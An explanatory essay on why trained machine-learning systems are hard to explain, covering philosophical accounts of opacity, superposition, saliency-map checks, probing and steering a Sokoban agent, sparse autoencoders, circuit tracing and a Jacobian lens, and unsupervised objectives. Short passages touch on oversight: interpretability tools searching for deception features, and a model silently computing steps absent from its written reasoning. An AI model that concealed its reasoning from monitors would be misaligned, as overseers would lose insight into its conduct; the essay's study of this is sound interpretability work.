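# Why it is hard to explain what a trained machine-learning system does and to trace what shaped it, especially when it learns without labels or by exploration

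## What does it mean to call a trained system opaque?

In machine learning, programmers write a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from data. Nobody writes out the rule that turns an input into an output. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans, game-playing agents and chatbots are all made this way. When one of them does something odd, people want to know what in the input led to the output, and what in the training made the system respond that way. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can answer either question, and researchers then call the system opaque.

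### How training works

The adjustable numbers are called the model's parameters, or weights. An old-fashioned spam filter has hundreds or thousands of them, and a large language model (the kind behind a chatbot) can have hundreds of billions. Training usually starts from random values. It also requires a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the trainers want.

A model that multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, is enough to show how gradient descent works. If w starts at 1 and a training example has input 2 and target 6, the model outputs 2 and the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so increasing w would reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves w in the direction opposite the slope, by a small fraction of the slope called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output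 becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The procedure then repeats from the new value of w.

With billions of parameters the step has the same form:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L_B(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, η is the learning rate, L_B is the average loss on a batch B (a small group of training examples), and ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one per parameter. The procedure shuffles the data and works through it batch by batch, often several times. Each step starts from the parameters left by the earlier steps. A random number generator sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure, from starting parameters to finished model.

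Most systems that people call opaque are neural networks, which are formulas built from layers of small units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by parameters, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

The source of the targets depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a labelled answer, such as a CT scan with a note on whether it shows a tumour. The trained model has to give answers for scans outside the training set.

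Unsupervised learning uses data without labelled answers. A clustering algorithm, for example, sorts customers into groups that nobody defined beforehand. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, so the text itself supplies the answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning and often count it as unsupervised.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulator or a conversation. It tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that score the results, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that always took its most probable action would never discover a better one, so it also explores by taking other actions, often at random. The data it learns from therefore depend on the random seed and on its own earlier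 behaviour.

### Opacity that remains with full access

American courts have used a program called COMPAS in sentencing and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) gives two unrelated reasons why it is opaque. The company that makes it will not disclose the algorithm, and the algorithm uses machine learning. A court order could address the secrecy. Any technical document is also opaque to readers without the training to follow it, which education can address. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best remedy depends on the case, which is a good reason to distinguish between cases.

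Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) examines the opacity that remains when skilled people have full access to a system, rather than opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise. In one of her examples, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider considered using deep neural networks to sort particle collisions. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting keeps only about 100 of them. Even with the code, the parameters and the data, the physicists would be unable to reconstruct why the system kept one event and discarded another, a prospect some of them called "a nightmare".

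Full access to a system's workings is not enough to make it transparent. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that examining a long enough program would take longer than a human life, and that a person who did finish would know every step without knowing how the steps together produced the result, or how much each contributed. A patient person with the weights of a small network can trace an image through its units and predict how the network will classify it, but won't learn from this why the classification is right, or why another network would classify images differently. A spectrum from black box to transparent, like the one in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore has to include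 systems that are transparent in principle but so complex that they are effectively black boxes.

### Inference-opacity and training-opacity

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the philosopher Anders Søgaard divides this remaining opacity into two kinds. A model is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, in general, how its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis with either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

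A well-known medical case involves both questions. Researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could tell how it reached its predictions. A simpler model with explicit rules, trained on the same records, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. As Sullivan recounts, these patients had a low death rate in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. The researchers inferred that the network had probably picked up the same pattern, and they decided against using it. They answered the inference question by examining the simpler model instead of the network itself, and they could answer the training question because someone knew how hospitals treat asthma.

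Other philosophers divide opacity differently. Boge, a philosopher of science, separates what-opacity, where nobody knows what the network has learned, from how-opacity, where nobody knows how it changed its function in response to data. Søgaard calls this loosely related to his own distinction. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: functional (knowing which algorithm a program carries out), structural (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened in one particular execution, with its hardware and input data). She notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Søgaard classes both of his opacities as functional. That suits inference-opacity but suits training-opacity less well, because the order in which batches arrived is a fact about one execution, which Creel's definitions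 place under run transparency.

### Which properties make a model opaque?

Writers have blamed several properties of neural networks for their opacity. To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse test, which removes the property from a network and checks whether the network becomes transparent, because it works only if the opacity has a single cause. Similarly, a book that is hard because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

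His transparent models are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions. One tree might put red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. Naive Bayes stores one probability for each feature and class, such as how often the word "good" occurs in positive reviews, and multiplies the probabilities that apply. A person can run either model, and work out its parameters from the data, by hand.

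| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Deciding case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No | Naive Bayes with a million parameters |
| Continuity | Computing with continuous values | No | No | Small Naive Bayes, which already does this |
| Nonlinearity | The output is more than a weighted sum of inputs | No | No | Small decision tree, which is already nonlinear |
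| Instrumentality | Parameters with no assigned meaning | No | No | A small tree that asks about a compound quantity, such as mass |
| Incrementality | Learning from one batch after another | No | Yes, unless order provably makes no difference | Perceptron |

Søgaard argues that size can make a model opaque, though many machine-learning researchers would say that a huge Naive Bayes model is still readable one parameter at a time. In Søgaard's example, a positive film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. "These eight outweigh those four" explains the prediction, if crudely. With thousands of words on each side, nobody can keep the whole comparison in mind, and often no short list of words decides the result. Training is still easy to explain, because each parameter is a simple statistic of the data.

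Nonlinearity does not explain opacity, because many simple functions are nonlinear, such as an income tax with a threshold. Søgaard chains two such functions: let f(x) be 3x + 4 when x is above 30 and x otherwise, and let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 when f(x) is above 15 and x otherwise. The chain is easy to work out by hand. It returns x up to 15, then 4x + 3 up to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond that. He accepts that a long chain would be baffling, but attributes this to its length, which is a matter of size. He makes the same argument about instrumentality. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no stranger than the concept of mass, which combines volume and density, and a unit that combines ten thousand inputs is hard to grasp because of their number.

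### What the order of the data does

Søgaard illustrates incrementality with the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s. A simplified version with two weights shows the problem. The model scores a point by multiplying each coordinate by its corresponding weight and adding the results, and it classifies the point as positive if the score is above zero. The weights start at (0,0). If a positive training example does not score above zero, the training procedure adds the example's coordinates to the weights; otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. The two training examples, (2,1) and (1,3), are both positive.

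| | (2,1) comes first | (1,3) comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights after the first example | (2,1) | (1,3) |
| Score of the second example | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5, so no change | 1·2 + 3·1 = 5, so no change |
| Final weights | (2,1) | (1,3) |
| Score of the new point (2,−1) | 4 − 1 = 3, positive | 2 − 3 = −1, not positive |

Both models classify both training examples correctly, and further passes through the data would not change either model. But they classify (2,−1) differently. The example responsible for that classification is (2,1) in one run and (1,3) in the other, and in each run the example that came second had no effect. Both runs used the same data set, so we cannot tell from the data set alone which example was responsible.

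The starting values matter too. If the seed had set the weights to (2,1), both examples would have scored 5 and neither would have changed the weights. The finished model would have the same weights as the one that learned from the example (2,1), but no data would have shaped it. Søgaard uses a coincidence of this kind to show that incrementality has no bearing on inference-opacity, since two identical networks are equally easy or hard to read, whatever their histories. Incrementality does bear on training-opacity, because an expert would need to know the history.

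Batch-by-batch learning does not always have this effect. ID5R, an algorithm that grows a decision tree as examples arrive, provably builds the same tree whatever order they come in, but the related algorithms ID4 and ID5 do not. Networks have no such guarantee, though how far real training runs diverge has to be measured.

Søgaard gives a further reason for calling even a two-parameter network training-opaque: engineers either don't store the order of the batches or delete it after training. This is a weaker reason, since they can keep the seed and a log. For the two-weight perceptron, a two-line log is enough to explain everything. For a large network, the log would contain too much information to read. Søgaard estimates that there would be at least m × n² interactions to summarise for m batches and n parameters. With a million of each, the individual parameter changes alone (m × n) would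 number a trillion. A complete record therefore makes training-opacity resemble inference-opacity, because all the information is available but there is far too much to read. Influence functions and similar methods are attempts to trace behaviour to data without reading the whole record.

### Does the argument hold?

A test that adds one property at a time cannot detect properties that matter only together. In Søgaard's own decision tree, for example, neither an object's colour nor its shape alone determines its class, but the two together do. Perhaps neural networks are opaque because they are large, nonlinear and full of meaningless parameters all at once.

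Søgaard raises this objection himself and gives two replies. First, not every neural network has all five properties, since some leave out the nonlinear functions and others use parameters with only two possible values. Second, the properties that relevant networks do share (size, instrumentality and incrementality) also belong to other algorithms, including online random forests, which are large collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples. People often regard random forests as transparent. Søgaard also reports that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and offers the bold hypothesis that there are none. He admits that he cannot prove that size is the only source of this opacity.

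These replies show that a small model can be instrumental and incremental and still be clear, but not that a large network is only as opaque as a large Naive Bayes model. Søgaard grants that the dependencies inside dense networks add complexity. The random forests are also awkward evidence for him, because by his own argument about size a large forest should be opaque, and he ends up claiming transparency only for small ones.

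In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton and Søgaard agree that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less simulatable than a compact neural network. A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is still decomposable if its features are words, while a neural network of that size generally is not, but both get the same label under Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity.

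The argument also uses "size" in more than one sense, first for the number of parameters and later for the length of a chain of functions. Lipton separates the size of a model from the amount of computation behind one prediction, and a small model can require a lot of computation. For example, a rule that replaces x by r·x·(1 − x) a thousand times has only one parameter, r, but for some values of r nobody could say by inspection why a particular input ends where it does. Søgaard could reply that a thousand repetitions are a kind of size, but then the hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque is no longer about parameters.

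Boge goes further and holds that what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks. He contrasts them with computer simulations. A climate scientist begins with concepts of the atmosphere and the ocean and writes them into the program, whereas a network begins with data and can come to rely on properties of the data that nobody had named. Søgaard objects that people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning algorithms too, such as kernel methods and stacked ensembles, so what-opacity must be something else if it is unique to networks. Søgaard has the better case on uniqueness, because other algorithms also build combinations of inputs that no designer chose. But Boge's question about what was learned remains. Counting parameters does not answer it, and it is hardest to answer when the training data had no labels to specify what the system should learn.

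### Compared with whom?

When a network replaces a human decision-maker, that human is the natural baseline for judging how opaque the network is. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have by chance all had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with shallow breathing at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows and complains to the health board, which has to find out why she made the diagnosis. Asking Mary may not help, because introspection is unreliable and she may be unaware that she associates bushy eyebrows with sleep apnea. She may also no longer remember the patients who led her to make that association.

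Mary is thus opaque in both of Søgaard's senses, and her opacity is harder to remedy. Both she and a network decide through processes too complex to follow, but a computer can print the network's entire process, while Mary's is inaccessible. An engineer can also record a network's training history, but recording Mary's would require something like lifelong brain monitoring. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, though he allows that people may be preferable on other grounds, such as their legal status. Lipton likewise finds none of his forms of transparency in humans, and warns that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. According to a post at Crooked Timber (2026), opacity can be a practical matter, a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of observing the process behind it, and human minds are often opaque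 in this sense to each other, and sometimes to themselves.

By Creel's argument, a printout of every computation is a poor explanation, so the network would have little advantage over Mary if the health board could only print its computations. But the board could also rerun the network on Eric's record with only the eyebrows changed, or train a second copy without the bushy-eyebrowed patients and compare the two. It could at best show Mary invented cases, and she would probably guess what they were for.

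## Why can a network's reasons not be read from its weights?

If the health board printed the network's computations on Eric's record, one line might show that unit 212 in the third layer output 0.83, along with the thousand inputs and weights that produced that number. Nobody could use this line to explain the diagnosis without knowing what unit 212 responds to.

If every unit responded to one nameable thing, the board could translate the printout line by line. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier like this, in which one unit responds to the colour red and another to dog snouts. Some units in real image networks do behave this way. In large language models such units seem to be rare, and a typical unit is active for several unrelated things. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

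### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the units output) rather than to a single unit.

For example, a layer with two units might represent three features of a text: it is in French (A), it is about chess (B), or it contains computer code (C). When A is present, the network adds (1, 0) to the two units' activations. For B it adds (−0.5, 0.87), and for C it adds (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the three pairs point 120 degrees apart. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the two products. A function called ReLU then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

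| Features present | The two units | Recovered A, B, C | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The storage works perfectly when only one feature is present. With two, each is recovered at half strength, and with all three, the activations cancel and nothing is recovered. This is called interference. The first unit also outputs −0.5 both for chess alone and for code alone, so nobody could tell the two apart from that unit.

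Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze made-up features into fewer dimensions and recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. For a network without ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

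L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its arrow. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows when arrows are not at right angles to each other. Without ReLU, the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions never outweighs the interference. ReLU changes this by removing negative interference, as in the first two rows of the table.

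Rarity matters because the damaging kind of interference occurs only when two features are present at once. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, a given pair occurs together in only one text in 10,000. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that the benefit of storing a feature grows in proportion to its frequency p, while the harm from these collisions grows with p². Real networks also have thousands of dimensions, and the number of arrows that fit at almost right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

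Superposition helps explain why a network is harder to read than a Naive Bayes model of the same size. The network's weights connect one mixture of features to another. But the direct demonstration comes from tiny networks with invented data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this result applies to real networks.

### Maps of what mattered in the input

A researcher can also ignore the hidden units and ask which parts of the input mattered. A saliency map does this for an image. The simplest kind computes the slope of the output score with respect to each pixel and highlights the pixels where it is steepest. For a picture of a bird, the map often outlines the bird, so the network seems to have answered "bird" for a good reason.

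In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. In another, they trained a network on randomly labelled images, from which it could learn nothing useful about the real classes. A map that explains the network ought to change a lot in both cases, but some methods were independent of both the model and the training data. The paper compares these methods to edge detection, which finds outlines in any picture and requires no training.

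*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the plain slope map changed markedly when the weights were randomized, but that a variant that multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value still showed the bird's outline throughout. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance.

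Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. A map that passes might highlight Eric's eyebrows without telling the board whether their thickness, their colour or the shadow under them affected the output.

### Probes

A researcher has to look at the network's activations to find out what it has computed from the eyebrows. The researcher picks a concept, records the activations on many inputs, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from those activations. A linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each class k, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns.

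If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. For example, the activations of a scan classifier could reveal which hospital's machine took the scan, yet erasing that information might leave every diagnosis unchanged. To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to alter that information and see whether the output changes.

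### A game-playing agent with readable plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and good play seems to need planning. The agent's designers gave it no explicit model of the game to use for looking ahead. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play.

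Each of the three layers in the agent's network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no push was coming. Other probes predicted the agent's next arrival on the square. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for one square, and it did far better than a probe given the same part of the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

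Next they tested whether the agent used these routes. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long way to push a box. Normally the agent took the short way. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

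g′ = g + wₖ

The walking agent then solved the level by the long way in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the researchers added random vectors of similar size. For box routes, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. Results with random vectors varied widely, so the walking comparison is less reliable than the averages make it look. The clearest difference was for box routes at the third layer, where the success rate was 80.6% with the probe's vectors and 4.1% with random ones.

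In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on a closely related network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels without using probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. They found that many channels directly represent a movement, such as "a box on this square will go right", and counted 59 as part of the plan. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen plan channels by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

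Once the channels were labelled, the weights between them became readable too. One small grid of weights extends a route by a square in the direction of travel, and another extends it backward from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along the route until the route disappears. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

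This also explains why the agent prefers short routes, even though nothing in the plan channels represents length. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When they also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

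The probes of Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in most trials, so Taufeeque and colleagues go too far in concluding that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one. Their reason is that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and including those channels does make steering less effective. Steering the agent's own movements worked 53% of the time through the channels and 21% through earlier probes.

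A good deal of this network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they call their work a partial reverse-engineering. Bush and colleagues found that the plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time, but this timing doesn't identify the experiences that produced the plans. They also leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

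### Finding features without a list of concepts

The Sokoban network was easier to interpret than a language model because its layers had the same layout as the board, and because anyone who knows the game can guess which concepts a planner would need. A language model has no board, and nobody can list in advance everything it might represent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without such a list. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, zero for most of them, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

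L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The three-feature example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could mean one unit each of French and chess, or two units of French, two of chess and one of code, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first.

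After training, researchers label an entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. Many labels fit well. This raised the hope that an SAE could list every feature in a model, and that safety researchers could then check the list.

That hope presupposes that there is one correct list to find, which Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights. They then matched the 32,768 entries of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if it and its match pointed in nearly the same direction in both encoder and decoder (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). Only 42% of the features were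 shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times the size of Pythia 160M, 30% were.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other SAE was active on fragments of words. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

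The size of the effect depends on the SAE's design and training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported SAE training that was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the sparsity penalty above than with a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it and so moved the method further from a single list.

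More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart in another SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. As groups, however, they reflected the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space across seeds, so two SAEs can represent the same region with different individual features.

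An explanation built on SAE features can be correct even if those features depend on the seed. If suppressing a feature changes the model's answer, it does so whether or not a second SAE would have found that feature. But two correct explanations of one answer may name different features, and the absence of a feature from one SAE's dictionary, such as a feature for deception, is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. A sensible precaution is to repeat an important explanation with a second SAE and check whether the main steps still appear.

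### Tracing the steps of one answer

A list of features does not show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for connecting them. A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, built from sparse features much like those of an SAE. The training loss again adds a sparsity penalty to a reconstruction error.

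The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them, and the arrows into a feature add up to its input. To make the sums exact, the researchers freeze the attention pattern (which words the model draws information from) and add error nodes for whatever the substitute gets wrong. They prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

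*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside these steps.

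The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the steps in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The health board was looking for this kind of reason, a named intermediate step with a demonstrated effect.

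Such results come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In tests on a smaller model, the best substitute on its own predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts. Changing the features has similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects diverge over further layers.

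One source of failure is that the method freezes attention, taking it as given. Given a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

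### Words the model is ready to produce

In a paper Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations alters the final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix of slopes, J. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, multiplies a layer's activations by J and then applies the model's own final step for choosing words. This gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce at some point. The J-space consists of the activation patterns that can be made by combining a few of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25.

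In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials with different categories, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part worked 59% of the time, while swapping the outside part worked 5% of the time, even though the outside part accounted for about 93% of the representation's variance.

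Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of this follows from how the lens works, since it selects directions by their effect on the model's words. More surprisingly, suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but impaired its more complex internal reasoning. But most of the activity lies outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word).

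The model also relies on information that the lens does not show. It correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked it when the events took place.

People outside Anthropic have begun to examine this work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired much of it, report several rounds of exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers. Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their queries, so their commentary is closer to a peer review than to a replication. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and finds no proof either way about whether Claude has experiences.

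Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they can also compute steps that never appear in that text. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" while the model was writing the word "crookedly".

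## What changes when a model learns without labels?

A radiologist checking a supervised tumour detector knows what a good explanation should point to. The training labels marked tumours, so if a map of what influenced the output highlights the hospital's stamp on the scan, the detector has a fault. An unsupervised learner has no labels to provide that standard. Its training objective is computed from the data alone, and very different descriptions of the data can score equally well.

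### One data set, two groupings

The k-means algorithm divides points into k groups, or clusters. Each group has a centre, and the algorithm tries to make the total squared distance from the points to their centres small:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is a point, c(i) is its group and μ_c(i) is the centre of that group. The algorithm starts with k centres, often k of the points picked at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

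Suppose a shop owner wants to divide four customers into two groups, based on how many kilometres each lives from the shop and how many children each has. The customers' values, in that order, are (0,0), (0,2), (3,0) and (3,2).

| | Start from (0,0) and (3,0) | Start from (0,0) and (0,2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | Left: (0,0), (0,2). Right: (3,0), (3,2) | Bottom: (0,0), (3,0). Top: (0,2), (3,2) |
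| New centres | (0,1) and (3,1) | (1.5,0) and (1.5,2) |
| Squared distance from each point to its centre | 1 | 2.25 |
| Total | 4 | 9 |

The second grouping is worse, but the algorithm keeps it. Each point's squared distance is 2.25 to its own centre and 6.25 to the other, so no point changes group. Two of the six possible pairs of starting customers lead to this result. One run separates nearby customers from distant ones, and the other separates parents from people without children. An owner who saw only the second result would have no reason to suspect a problem.

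The usual precaution is to run k-means from many starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total, which here is left and right. But which grouping has the lowest total depends on the units. Three kilometres is 1.86 miles, so if the owner records distances in miles, the total for top and bottom falls to 3.47 while the total for left and right stays at 4. The grouping by children now has the lowest total, even though the owner did not choose miles in order to make children matter more than distance.

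### Autoencoders, contrastive learning and next-token prediction

Like a sparse autoencoder, an ordinary autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder compresses the input x into a short list of numbers called a code. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖². For an image, this error is a sum over pixels, so a large area of background can contribute more to the error than a small tumour.

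A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a range of likely codes for each input, and training also pushes the codes towards a simple distribution that the designer picks in advance. It maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the decoder can rebuild x from its code z. The second term measures how far the distribution of codes for x, q(z|x), is from the simple distribution p(z). β is the weight on this penalty and equals 1 in the standard version.

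Contrastive learning works by comparison. SimCLR, a well-known method for images, makes two altered copies of every image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training makes the representations of the two copies similar and pushes the representations of different images apart. For copies a and b of one image, the loss is

−log( exp(s(a,b)/τ) / Σ_c exp(s(a,c)/τ) )

where s is similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the copies in the batch other than a itself. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Someone who includes recolouring is therefore deciding that colour matters less, which would be a poor decision for a system that later has to judge whether fruit is ripe. CLIP, from OpenAI, uses a similar loss to match images from the internet with the text that accompanies them.

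Training a language model minimises −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), which adds up how improbable each token in a text was under the model. Each prediction does have a right answer, the token that actually came next, but the loss doesn't specify how the model should arrive at it. A model could predict the next word of a medical report from the patient's symptoms or from the hospital's habits of phrasing, and the loss is the same if the predictions are equally good. Similarly, when agents practise skills without a reward from the task, nobody has specified which skills they should acquire.

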